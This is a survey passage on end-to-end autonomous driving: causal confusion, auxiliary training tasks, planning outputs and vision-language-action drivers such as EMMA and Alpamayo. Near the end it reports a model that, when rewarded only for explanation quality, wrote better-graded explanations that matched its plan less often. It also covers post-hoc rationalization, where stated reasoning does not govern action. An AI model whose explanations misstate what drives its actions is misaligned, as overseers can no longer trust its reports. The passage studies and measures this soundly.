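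Those results are convincing for tasks in which the researchers had added the misleading cue themselves. Driving is harder because a camera image isn't already separated into factors, and researchers can't safely test a series of confused policies in traffic. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, removed the need for rewards and expert labels by varying the state in which each demonstration starts. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes a true cause from the policy's input. They tested it on balancing a pole and moving a simulated robot arm, and they too assumed that the factors were already separate.

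### Copycat policies

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) noticed that the misleading cue in all of de Haan's experiments was the previous action. They named this the copycat problem and proposed that it arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover the previous action from its inputs, both of which are true of ordinary driving.

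They looked for copying in six simulated robots, whose policies received the current observation and the one before it. For each robot, the team trained a second network to predict every action from the previous nine. If a policy copies, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were in all six tasks. The error in predicting the policy's actions was about 3 times smaller than the error for the expert's in a running robot called the half-cheetah, and 38 times smaller in a humanoid. The policies whose actions were most predictable, relative to the expert's, tended to earn the least reward. Some half-cheetahs never started moving, like the stopped cars in CARLA.

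Their remedy uses two networks with opposing aims. An encoder E turns the observations into a compact description e, from which a network F chooses the action. An adversary D tries to recover the previous action, and training pushes the encoder to make that difficult. But the previous action is usually also the right one now, so erasing all trace of it would leave F with little to go on. The adversary therefore also receives the correct current action, and the encoder has to hide only what the previous action would add to it. Leaving out a further term that limits the total information in e, the objective is

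minimise over E and F, maximise over D: ℓ(F(e), aₜ) − α ℓ(D(e, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ is the expert's current action, aₜ₋₁ is the previous one, and α sets how strongly the encoder must hide the past. Wen and colleagues report significant improvements across their tasks, none of which was driving. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes their later network, PrimeNet, in which a model that sees one frame proposes an action and a model that sees several frames receives the proposal as an extra input. The first model has little past motion to copy because it sees only one frame.

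### Wrong cause or distribution shift?

Spencer and colleagues (2021) objected to the causal explanation, arguing that much of the failure comes from feedback between a policy's actions and its inputs, a kind of distribution shift. The policy relies on an input that predicts the driver's action very well in the recordings, but on the road its own actions change that input. On this view, engineers need to train the policy on the situations its own driving produces, and don't need to find out which inputs cause the driver's actions.

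The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both explain why a policy can have low error on recordings and still drive poorly. DAgger should help under either account, since it removes the distribution shift and also adds examples in which the previous action is wrong. The growth of the inertia problem in NoCrash is also consistent with both. The extra recordings contained the same link between being stopped and staying stopped, and they didn't show what happens after the policy makes a mistake.

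ALVINN's ditch example shows that feedback from a policy's own actions doesn't explain every case of causal confusion. When the van drove the other way, the ditch was on the wrong side from the first image, before the network had steered. Feedback may have made the swerving worse, but it can't have been the original cause. Feedback could still explain most copying of past motion, since the policy's actions determine the car's past motion.

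A simulator would allow a more direct test. One policy would train on an expert's correct actions in thousands of scenes that start at random speeds, including a standstill at a green light. This would break the link between speed and action without letting the learner drive. A second policy, with the same inputs and number of examples, would train on labelled situations from its own driving. If random speeds alone fixed the inertia problem, the better explanation would be that the network had mistaken speed for a cause of the expert's actions. If only the second policy drove well, feedback from the policy's own driving would matter in its own right.

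*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a work on robot learning, groups the inertia and copycat problems with cases where robots rely on the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. It treats the choice of name as less important than the lack of a general cure. DAgger is general but resource-intensive. The other fixes were each made for one case, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. The paper also describes a network for which copying an input is the exact solution of the training problem, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

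### How well the remedies work

Researchers have tested several remedies in simulated driving. The figures below come from different simulators and tasks, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Without it | With it | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the car's speed from the image | 66% of trips completed on empty streets, 13% in dense traffic | 90% and 24% | Yes, in CARLA |
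| Leave out past positions | 2.9 interventions | 1.3 interventions | Yes, in Grand Theft Auto V |
| Train on where the driver looked | Plain behavior cloning | Driving score about 8% higher | Yes, in CARLA |
| Use lanes and predicted traffic as training targets | Driving score of 42 | 78 | Yes, in CARLA |
| Causal intervention inside the network | Driving score of 43 | 50 | Yes, in CARLA |
| Causal intervention, with the speed input set to zero | Average planning error of 6.9 m | 4.8 m | No |
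| Add speed, then target points, in later training stages | No separate figure | Better than two NVIDIA models | Yes, in AlpaSim, for the whole recipe |

**Speed prediction.** CILRS uses the same image network to predict speed and to drive. To predict speed, the network has to pick up visual clues such as free space, bends and traffic lights, which makes the policy less dependent on the speed input. The table shows results in a new town and new weather. The 24-point gain in success on empty streets is much larger than the 4% variation Codevilla and colleagues found there between training runs. The 11-point gain in dense traffic could easily be chance, given a variation of 38%, and in regular traffic success rose only from 54% to 56%. Some cars still stopped and never started again.

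The simplest remedy is to leave history out of the network's input, but a single frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. Leaving out history also doesn't prevent the inertia problem if the policy still receives the speed of the car it controls.

**Gaze supervision.** People tend to look at what matters for their next action, so Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded drivers' eye movements during 71 minutes of driving in CARLA, on ten tasks chosen for their potential to cause confusion. The software maps where the driver looked around each moment, and training penalises the image network if its activity is concentrated elsewhere. Gaze data is used only in training, so the finished policy needs no eye tracker.

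The driving score rose by 8.2% on routes from the recordings and by 8.5% under new combinations of weather and light. However, the team trained only one model per method, and the NoCrash experiments showed how much two training runs can differ. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say that they did not design the method for the copycat problem. The method raised the average score by 27% in Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, compared with 13% in the normal games. A player has no reason to look at the printed action, so the gaze map steers the network away from it. A gaze map can't exclude motion across successive frames in this way, because the motion isn't confined to one place in the image.

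Huang and colleagues blame causal confusion mainly on small deviations in the demonstrations due to driving style, weather or imprecise control. Their training method, perception-guided supervision (PGS), replaces points on the recorded path with nearby points on the centre line of the lane, as NVIDIA had done with PilotNet. It also trains the network to choose a lane and penalises plans that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users.

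PGS scored 78 on Bench2Drive, while VAD, the network its design is based on, scored 42. Comparing versions of PGS is more informative. On merging and overtaking tasks, the version trained by plain imitation succeeded 15% of the time and the full version 54%. A version without any imitation loss succeeded 33% of the time, although its plans were on average 2.9 metres from the expert's. PGS drove much less comfortably than VAD, scoring 12 on the benchmark's comfort measure compared with VAD's 46. The closed-loop gains are large, but they are weak evidence about whether PGS copies past motion less. A driver who wanders 20 cm from the lane centre makes the training target noisy, which is a different problem from a policy that repeats its last action. The experiments also didn't vary the car's past motion to see how the plan changed.

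**Causal intervention.** Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, start from a standard formula for removing the influence of a common cause:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) P(z)

Y is the action, S is an input and z is the context that influences both. In the inertia problem, S could be whether the car is stationary and z the colour of the traffic light. Suppose drivers always go at green and stay at red, and the light is red in 90% of the frames in which the car is stationary. In the recordings, a stationary car drives off in only 10% of frames. If the light is green in 70% of all frames, the formula gives a stationary car a 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, or 70%, probability of driving off. A moving car has the same 70% probability of continuing, so the speed itself has no effect on the decision.

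A real network has no complete list of contexts, so CausalVAD approximates one by sorting VAD's internal descriptions of objects, lanes and other road users into 19 clusters. It then estimates the part of each description that the clusters predict and subtracts it. It doesn't adjust the speed input directly.

To measure reliance on speed, Tang and colleagues gave both planners false speeds on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. With the speed set to zero, the average planning error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres for a small version of VAD and from 0.54 to 4.80 metres for CausalVAD. Both errors grew about ninefold, so CausalVAD was hardly better in relative terms. It did clearly better with an absurd speed of 100 metres per second, where its error was 6.0 metres compared with VAD's 18.3. But any planner should do worse with a false speed, because a car's position in one second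 depends on its current speed. A better test of copying would keep the speed correct and add a braking car ahead. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, CausalVAD raised the driving score by 7 points and the success rate from 14% to 19%.

**Adding speed and target points late.** The training recipe that KE:SAI published in November 2026 withholds the tempting inputs until the network can manage without them. It has three stages:

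1. The network learns perception from camera images, without the car's speed or any target points.
2. A planner joins it and receives the speed. It learns to drive without target points, so at a fork it has to choose a branch from the scene alone.
3. The planner receives up to three target points, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead, while the perception network stays fixed. The software removes each point with a probability of 91%, so about 75% of the examples have none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75).

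This resembles what Pomerleau did with ALVINN's extra input in 1988. KE:SAI aimed to prevent a speed shortcut, in which the policy keeps its current speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Unlike DAVE, the network also receives an image from one second earlier, because a single frame doesn't show motion.

Adding the target points last worked better than supplying them from the start with the same amount of computing. The finished policy outperformed NVIDIA's Alpamayo models in AlpaSim, but the models also differed in design and training data, so this comparison can't isolate how much introducing speed late contributed. Measuring that would require training the same network with speed available from the first stage and counting how often each version brakes too late.

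## Choosing what the network predicts besides the plan

Most end-to-end driving networks learn to locate nearby cars, map the lanes or forecast where other road users will go, as well as to output a plan. The car doesn't need to display these extra outputs to drive, but training on them changes how much the network learns from each recording.

### Why add extra outputs

Recorded driving gives a network many pixels as input but few target values for its plan. UniAD, a network from 2023, uses six cameras, and its planner is trained to match six points on the human driver's path, which amount to 12 numbers. Another part of UniAD is trained to mark which cells of a 200 by 200 grid around the car contain a vehicle, now and at four later moments, which gives 200,000 yes-or-no targets for the same scene. If the network plans badly because it overlooked a van, it is hard to tell why from the error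 in those 12 numbers, but the grid will be wrong in the cells where the van is.

Early end-to-end networks had no outputs besides the plan, which made them hard to train and interpret, according to *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). With extra outputs, an engineer investigating needless braking can check whether the network detected a car that wasn't there.

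Training can still adjust the whole network for planning, because the extra tasks only add terms to the loss. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the usual form:

L_total = L_plan + Σₖ λₖ Lₖ

L_plan is the planning error, Lₖ is the error on extra task k, and λₖ sets how much that task counts. If two tasks need different features from the same layers, training on one can make the other worse, a problem called negative transfer.

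The extra tasks also need labels. Xu and colleagues describe manual labels as accurate but too expensive to produce at the scale these networks need. Automatic labels are cheaper, but they can be noisy or misaligned with the sensor data. Xu and colleagues recommend manual labels for rare and dangerous scenes and automatic ones for ordinary driving.

### UniAD, task by task

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, built UniAD so that each task could use the results of earlier ones. The tasks communicate mainly through queries. A query is a list of numbers, 256 in UniAD, that represents one thing in the scene, such as a car or a lane. It begins with learned values and collects information through attention, which in its standard form is

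q_new = q + Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the query and j runs over the places or objects it can draw on. For each of them, the network computes two lists of numbers, kⱼ and vⱼ, of length d. The weights wⱼ add up to 1, and the better kⱼ matches the query, the more of vⱼ is added to the query. A modular stack would pass on a box with a position, size and speed, but a query can carry details that no engineer thought to include, and training can adjust it when the plan is wrong.

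UniAD works in six steps:

1. **Bird's-eye view.** An image network processes the camera pictures. An existing network called BEVFormer converts the result into a grid of features covering about 102 by 102 metres.
2. **Tracking.** A set of 900 queries searches the grid for road users. A query that finds one follows it through later frames. One additional query represents the ego vehicle.
3. **Mapping.** Another 300 queries look for lanes, dividers and pedestrian crossings, and one more marks the drivable area.
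4. **Motion forecasting.** The queries for road users exchange information with each other and with the map queries. The network outputs six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds.
5. **Occupancy.** The network predicts which grid cells vehicles will occupy over the next two seconds.
6. **Planning.** The ego vehicle's query, combined with the route command, draws on the grid once more and produces a three-second trajectory.

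A final correction moves the planned trajectory τ̂ away from the cells that the network expects to be occupied. It searches for the trajectory τ that minimises

‖τ − τ̂‖² + 5 Σₜ D(τₜ)

where D is large when the position at time t is close to occupied cells and falls off with distance. This correction runs only when the network drives, so training never takes it into account.

The planner can use information the tracker misses. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the tracker at first missed a car approaching an intersection at high speed, but the planner's attention was already concentrated on it. This is good for safety, but it means the list of detected cars doesn't show everything that affects the plan.

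Hu and colleagues trained UniAD in two stages on 16 NVIDIA A100 processors. The network first learned tracking and mapping, then all the tasks together. To save memory, they kept the image network fixed throughout and the bird's-eye-view converter fixed in the second stage. Planning errors therefore never changed how UniAD processed pixels, and its training was end-to-end only from the bird's-eye-view grid onwards.

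The extra tasks also slowed the network from 4.2 frames per second with object detection alone to 1.8 with all tasks running, both on one A100. At the slower rate, a car going 50 km/h travels almost 8 metres between plans.

Hu and colleagues trained versions of their network on different combinations of tasks to find out which tasks helped planning, and tested them on nuScenes recordings. The collision rate is the share of plans that would have hit a recorded road user.

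| Tasks in training | Average distance from the human's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and planning | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| The same, with occupancy | 1.00 m | 0.43% |
| All tasks, but as separate outputs without links | 1.15 m | 0.94% |

Motion forecasting and the perception tasks that support it brought the plan closer to the human's path, while occupancy prediction accounted for most of the drop in collisions. Tracking and mapping helped indirectly by reducing the average forecasting error from 0.82 to 0.74 metres. The version with separate outputs did worse than planning alone, so the extra labels helped here only when the planner could use the results. This may be partly because the converter was fixed in the second stage, so the extra tasks could not improve the grid that the planner uses.

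### Sensor fusion, vector maps and parallel modules

A laser scanner measures distance well but can't detect the colour of a traffic light. Earlier methods combined laser and camera data by using geometry to match each laser point with the part of the image showing the same spot. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) used attention instead, so the network can relate a traffic light in the image to a car elsewhere in the laser data. In CARLA, this reduced collisions per kilometre by 48% compared with geometric matching. The network also learned to output a map, depth and the positions of objects. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that InterFuser, also from 2022, combined sensor fusion with safety constraints.

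Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *VAD* that dense grids take a lot of computation and don't show where one object ends and the next begins. VAD reduces computation in the middle of the network by describing lanes and road edges as lines made of a few points, and other road users as individual objects with predicted paths. According to *PRISM* (2026), queries for all of these exchange information with a query for the ego vehicle, and that query then produces the plan.

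Jiang and colleagues reported that VAD ran 2.5 times as fast as the previous best method, UniAD, and had a 29% lower collision rate. The speed gain is believable, but the collision figure is not, because the two networks' collision rates were calculated differently. Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) found in *PARA-Drive* that VAD's three-second result averaged every time step up to three seconds, whereas UniAD's covered only the last one. Without that averaging, VAD's collision rate was 0.51% instead of 0.21%.

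When both were scored the same way, VAD's collision rate was 0.30% and UniAD's was 0.40%. On the 686 frames that involved turns or lane changes, the order reversed, with 0.34% for VAD and 0.15% for UniAD. At three seconds, those percentages amount to six frames with a collision for VAD and five for UniAD, far too few to rank the two designs.

Weng and colleagues then removed parts of UniAD to see which links the planner needed. Removing both the link from mapping to motion forecasting and the final correction cut the distance from the human's path from 0.83 to 0.53 metres and the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.13%. The correction had tended to produce zigzag paths near groups of objects. In Hu and colleagues' earlier test, however, the correction lowered the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%. The later result is more trustworthy because the original scoring used a coarse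 grid and ignored the direction the ego vehicle was facing. It counted collisions in 0.38% of cases even for the path the human had driven.

Another of their experiments supports the use of queries. When the planner received boxes from the forecasting module instead of the bird's-eye-view grid, its plans were 1.10 metres from the human's path on average. With queries from the same module, the average distance was 0.54 metres. But a planner with access to the grid did just as well without boxes or queries.

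PARA-Drive therefore runs mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy and planning side by side from the same grid. The planner doesn't need the other modules' output, so engineers can switch them off while the car drives, or run them occasionally for a display or a safety check. With them off, PARA-Drive is 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Jia, You and colleagues (2025) also object to running the tasks in sequence in *DriveTransformer*, because errors accumulate from one task to the next and training becomes unstable.

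The modules still matter during training, even though the planner never receives their outputs:

| Extra tasks in training | Distance from the human's path | Collision rate | Off the road | Out of the human's lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.57 m | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| Without mapping | 0.53 m | 0.16% | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| Without occupancy | 0.82 m | 0.64% | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| Without motion forecasting | 0.86 m | 0.60% | 4.05% | 4.49% |

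The planner needed both occupancy and motion forecasting, even though both concern where other vehicles will be. But when Weng and colleagues removed occupancy and let the planner use the forecasting queries directly, the collision rate was only 0.14%. So the number of labels a network needs depends partly on how its parts are connected.

All these figures come from recordings in which the car mostly goes straight, and a program without cameras can do well on those. One such program, AD-MLP, had a collision rate of 0.20% over all scenes, close to PARA-Drive's 0.17%. On turns and lane changes, AD-MLP's rate was 0.94%, compared with 0.14% for PARA-Drive.

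### Three ways to output a plan

UniAD, VAD and PARA-Drive use regression, in which the network outputs the coordinates of a trajectory and training reduces their distance from the human driver's. Regression is simple and fast, but it can average different reasonable actions. A route command prevents this at a fork but doesn't specify whether to pass a parked van now or wait for the oncoming car.

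A network can instead score a set of candidate trajectories and drive the best one. VADv2, the successor to VAD, assigns a probability to every trajectory in a large fixed set, as *Map-World* (2025) describes. The simplest way to train such a network is to minimise −log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of the candidate closest to the human's path. If half the drivers passed the van and half waited, this loss is lowest when each option has a probability of 0.5. The car then either passes or waits, rather than doing something in between.

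Hydra-MDP also starts from a fixed set of candidate trajectories, but it learns to predict more than their similarity to the human's. A program checks every candidate against the recording, for example for collisions, and the network learns to predict the results. *GGDriver* (2026) calls this distilling rule-based scores. The program can't run in the car because it needs a recording of what happened next, but the trained network can. A trajectory that no human drove may now get the highest score, so the network no longer purely imitates. UniAD's planning loss already included a collision penalty, which was a small step in this direction.

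DrivoR, which Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) present in *Driving on Registers*, generates its own 64 candidates for each scene. Its trajectory loss is

L = minᵢ ‖τᵢ − τ̂‖₁

where τ̂ is now the human's trajectory and τᵢ is candidate i. Only the closest candidate has to move towards the human's path, so the others remain free to cover different actions. A separate part of the network then predicts six scores for every candidate, including safety, progress and comfort. Engineers can change the weights of these scores after training, for instance to make the car more cautious.

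Diffusion planners generate trajectories from noise. In training, software adds random noise ε to a recorded trajectory τ:

τ_noisy = √α · τ + √(1 − α) · ε

The trajectory is almost intact when α is close to 1 and almost gone when α is close to 0. The network learns to recover the original from the noisy version and the scene. To plan, it starts with noise and removes it in several steps, and different starting noise can lead to different plans. Because many steps would take too long in a moving car, DiffusionDrive starts with typical trajectories, called anchors, and runs only the last part of the process. *Map-World* attributes DiffusionDrive's real-time speed to this approach.

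Kirby and colleagues compared all these approaches on the first version of NAVSIM, whose score penalizes collisions and leaving the road, and rewards progress and comfort.

| Driver | How it chooses a plan | Trained on the benchmark's own scores? | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Regression | No | 83.4 |
| TransFuser, camera-only version | Regression | No | 83.8 |
| PARA-Drive | Regression | No | 84.0 |
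| VADv2 | Scores a fixed set | No | 86.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | Diffusion | No | 88.1 |
| Hydra-MDP++ | Scores a fixed set | Yes | 91.0 |
| DrivoR | Generates and scores 64 candidates | Yes | 93.1 |
| Human | – | – | 94.8 |

The networks differ in many other ways, so the table can't show how much each output method contributes. Tests on DrivoR alone are more informative. On validation scenes, it scored 80.1 with a single candidate, which amounts to regression on the human's path. It scored 87.6 with 8 candidates and 90.0 with 64, but increasing the number to 128 didn't improve the score. Predicting one overall score instead of six lowered the score to 88.2.

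Having several candidates to choose from clearly helps on this benchmark, but Hydra-MDP++ and DrivoR also learned to predict the scores the benchmark uses. With additional simulated training data, DrivoR scored 94.6, just below the human's total. It beat the human on progress, 91.6 to 87.5, but lost nearly a point on collisions, where the human lost none.

Kirby and colleagues also tried adding a faster version of the human's trajectory as a second training target. This raised the validation score from 90.0 to 90.6, since the benchmark rewards progress. On a newer version of NAVSIM, which also places the car in positions it never occupied in the recording, the score fell from 39.4 to 37.8. That test had only seven scenes, but the drop makes sense because a car that starts out of position needs to drive more carefully.

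### Scoring speed instead of copying it

The advantage of rule-based scores is less certain in closed-loop tests, where the policy drives and the traffic reacts. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* (Aghajanzadeh et al., 2026) calls the evidence there mixed at best. Hydra-NeXt, a successor to Hydra-MDP, gained little from such scores, and another planner, SparseDriveV2, got its best results using only similarity to the expert.

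They suggest imitating the path but not the speed, since the road largely determines the path while several speeds may be reasonable. Their planner, CLAP-AD, predicts a path and then scores a range of speeds for collisions, red lights and stop signs. For a stop line at distance d, the deceleration needed from speed v is

a = v² / 2d

A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 25 metres from the line, needs to brake at a gentle 2 m/s² to stop there. At 20 metres per second, it needs 8 m/s², which is close to emergency braking. The training label is 1 if the braking would be comfortable and falls to 0 as the braking becomes too hard. The car can then drive at the highest safe speed, or the safe speed closest to the one its passenger has asked for.

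On Bench2Drive, CLAP-AD raised UniAD's driving score by 28.5 points and VAD's by 32.7. Some of these gains may come from the steering and speed controllers that came with the new planner, since the same researchers had shown how much the standard controller can distort UniAD's results. When added to TFv6, a stronger and more recent network, CLAP-AD followed requested speeds much better but slightly lowered the driving score.

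### Whether networks still need the extra labels

DrivoR, which never learns to output boxes, lanes or a bird's-eye view, is the best evidence that a planner can do without them. Its image network condenses each of four camera pictures into 16 lists of numbers called registers. The planner reads these 64 registers instead of the roughly 16,000 lists that the image network would otherwise pass on, and its score barely changes (90.0 instead of 90.2). DrivoR has about 40 million weights, compared with UniAD's 125 million.

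It also did well in closed-loop testing on HUGSIM, scoring 35.7 without any training in that simulator, while the camera-only TransFuser scored 23.7. By November 2026 other researchers were building on it. *RiSE-Drive* (2026), for example, introduced a new way of evaluating its candidates.

Part of the explanation is that DrivoR's image network, DINOv2, had already learned general visual features from a huge collection of unlabelled pictures before training on driving data. DrivoR scored 70.1 when its image network started from random weights, 87.5 when it started from a network trained on labelled photographs, and 90.0 with DINOv2. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a wider move towards pretrained image networks of this kind, which UniAD's developers did not use.

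DrivoR's training also uses 3D information indirectly. The program that supplies the correct scores needs the positions of the other cars and the road edges to detect a collision or a departure from the road, so people or software still had to label the recordings. But DrivoR's network doesn't have to reproduce those labels, so it doesn't need the extra layers and computing to do so.

*DriveZero*, whose camera-only policy learned from a privileged expert instead of human drivers, goes further by training without labels for objects, lanes or depth. It still scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, equal to the human score. But its image network learned to match the features of four existing models, including one for outlining objects and one for estimating depth, so its knowledge of shapes and distances still came from models built for those tasks.

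Other researchers continue to add labels. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness* trains existing planners to also locate traffic elements in three dimensions. CLAP-AD needs detected cars, traffic lights and stop signs to compute its speed scores, so engineers can trace a failure to the score that was wrong.

A network with a good pretrained image model no longer has to output objects and maps to score high on NAVSIM. It is harder to tell whether those outputs would still improve its driving, because DrivoR also differs from UniAD and PARA-Drive in its image network, candidates and training scores. A fairer test would train DrivoR with and without the extra outputs and compare their closed-loop driving. Leaving the outputs out also gives engineers less to inspect, because DrivoR's scores can show that the network predicts a collision but not which car it would hit.

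## Using vision-language models as drivers

DrivoR's image network was trained on ordinary pictures before it was trained to drive. Engineers can also start from a vision-language model, a large neural network that takes images and text as input and generates text. If they train it to output a driving plan too, researchers call it a vision-language-action model. It can also generate a written reason for its plan, which engineers can inspect.

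### Why start from web data

Some scenes that are rare in driving logs are common on the web. Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. A model trained on web pictures and descriptions of police officers and their gestures may already associate a raised palm with "stop", so the driving data only has to teach it how to stop the car.

A vision-language model's general knowledge can help it drive only if the model retains that knowledge after training on driving data. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) contains 7,285 questions about what affects the car in recorded scenes, such as whether it would still have driven on if the light had been red. Driving models were 2 to 34 percentage points less accurate than general models built on the same language model. The best of the 13 models tested answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four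 did worse than random guessing.

### EMMA: writing the plan as text

Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, turned Google's Gemini into a driver at Waymo. The model receives images from cameras around the car, a route command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written out as numbers. It then writes the car's future positions as text, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. The probability of a complete answer O is

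P(O | T, V) = Πᵢ P(oᵢ | o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, T, V)

Here T is the text input, V is the camera images and oᵢ is the i-th token. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the positions where the human driver went. This is behavior cloning with text as the output, and it needs no labelled objects or lanes.

On nuScenes, EMMA's three-second plans were 0.32 metres from the human's path on average. The same network trained from random weights averaged 0.37 metres, so pretraining helped. But a small network that receives the car's motion and no images averaged 0.35 metres, so a low error on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model understands the scene. Additional pretraining on about 203,000 hours of Waymo's own driving data reduced EMMA's error to 0.29 metres.

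Hwang and colleagues also trained EMMA to write a rationale with four parts: a description of the scene, the positions of important road users, what those road users are doing, and a driving decision such as keeping a low speed. Software produced all the training text. On Waymo's internal data, the last three parts together improved planning by 6.7%, while the scene description alone made no difference.

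EMMA planned about as well when it wrote the trajectory before the rationale as when it wrote the rationale first. A rationale written afterwards can't influence the plan, so most of the rationales' benefit probably came from training on the extra text, much as UniAD benefited from learning to predict occupancy.

These are all open-loop results. Hwang and colleagues noted that closed-loop testing would need realistic, expensive camera simulation. They also noted that EMMA would be hard to put in a car because it cannot use laser or radar data and needs a lot of computing power.

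### Alpamayo: labels that connect causes to decisions

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model, later renamed Alpamayo 1, that writes a short explanation and then plans about six seconds of driving. NVIDIA found that many explanations in existing driving datasets were vague ("be cautious"), some mentioned irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and some cited events that had not happened yet, because the labeller had watched the whole video.

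NVIDIA designed its labelling process, called Chain of Causation, to prevent this. Software finds a moment about half a second before the driver changes what the car is doing. The labeller picks out possible causes from the two seconds before that moment, and only then uses the next six seconds to identify the decision. The decision must come from a fixed list that includes yielding and changing lanes, and the label links it to its causes. NVIDIA labelled 700,000 video clips, mostly with models such as GPT-5, and aimed to have people verify about a tenth.

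The plan is a sequence of 64 accelerations and path curvatures, one for each tenth of a second. A simple model of vehicle motion converts them into positions, which avoids the jitter of recorded positions. During training the language model learns to output these values as tokens, but in the car a separate decoder generates them by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method described earlier. For recorded values a and random noise ε, training mixes the two:

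x = s·a + (1 − s)·ε

The decoder learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recording, for any s between 0 and 1. Suppose the recorded acceleration is 1 m/s² and the noise is −1. At s = 0.5, x is 0 and the correct direction is 2, so adding half of 2 to x gives the recorded value. To plan, the decoder starts from pure noise and takes five or ten steps in the directions it predicts.

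In NVIDIA's comparison, a model with this decoder drove 1.27 km between serious at-fault events, while a similar model that output tokens drove 0.59 km. The decoder's plans had comfortable acceleration 97% of the time, compared with 44% for the token model's plans.

### Alpamayo's imitation and reinforcement learning stages

The model first learns to output trajectories, then learns from the labelled clips by imitating both the explanation and the human's driving. To measure the effect of the explanations, NVIDIA trained a second model on the same clips without them. On difficult recordings, the best of six plans was 0.87 metres from the human's path for the model trained with explanations and 0.99 metres for the model trained without them.

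The closed-loop test used 75 difficult 20-second scenes in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator built from reconstructed recordings, in which other road users repeated their recorded movements. Explanations mainly helped the car stay on the road. It left the road in 11% of scenes with explanations and 17% without, a difference of four or five scenes. The rate of close encounters with other road users was similar (3% and 4%, each with an uncertainty of two or three points), as was the distance between at-fault events (0.87 and 0.86 km).

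After imitation learning, the explanation and the plan still often disagreed, and a final stage of reinforcement learning addressed this. A separate language model graded the explanation to give one reward. Another reward was 1 if simple rules found that the stated decision matched the planned motion, and 0 otherwise. A third was based on the safety and quality of the trajectory.

| Training | Distance from the human's path | Explanation grade (0–5) | Explanation matches plan | Close encounters |
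|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for the explanation | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Rewards for the explanation and matching | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| The same, with a safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When the model was rewarded only for good explanations, its explanations received much higher grades but described its plan less accurately.

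NVIDIA also used the model to drive a test car on city streets without an intervention. In the published example, the car stops for a red light at an intersection and then turns. The test shows that the model can run in a moving car, but it included too little driving to estimate how often a person would have to take over.

Later versions of Alpamayo do much better in AlpaSim. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), Alpamayo 1 scored 0.73, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 1.37 and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, has 34 billion weights, compared with 10 billion in each of the earlier two. It accepts input from up to seven cameras and, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), was trained on about 115,000 hours of driving and 3.7 million explanations.

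The larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, scores only slightly better on driving than Alpamayo 1.5. In the 913 test scenes, it scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 1.37 ± 0.10, so their uncertainty ranges overlap. Its open-loop error is 0.911 metres, compared with 0.916 for Alpamayo 1.5. On a benchmark of driving explanations, NVIDIA reports 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super and 0.502 for GPT-5.5, a general model.

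### Whether the written reasoning governs the action

An explanation can match the plan without influencing it. For example, a model may derive both the text "slow down for the pedestrian" and a plan to slow down from the same image. Alpamayo's decoder can plan without relying on the explanation because it also receives the language model's internal data on the images and the car's recent motion. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls this risk post-hoc rationalization and recommends tests that alter the text.

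Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They changed a model's explanation while keeping the images the same, measured how far the plan moved, and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording. The table gives the result as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras.

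| Change to the explanation | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 26% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Replace it with meaningless characters | 17% | 1% | 3% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| Rewrite the decision | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision | 1% | 3% | 18% |

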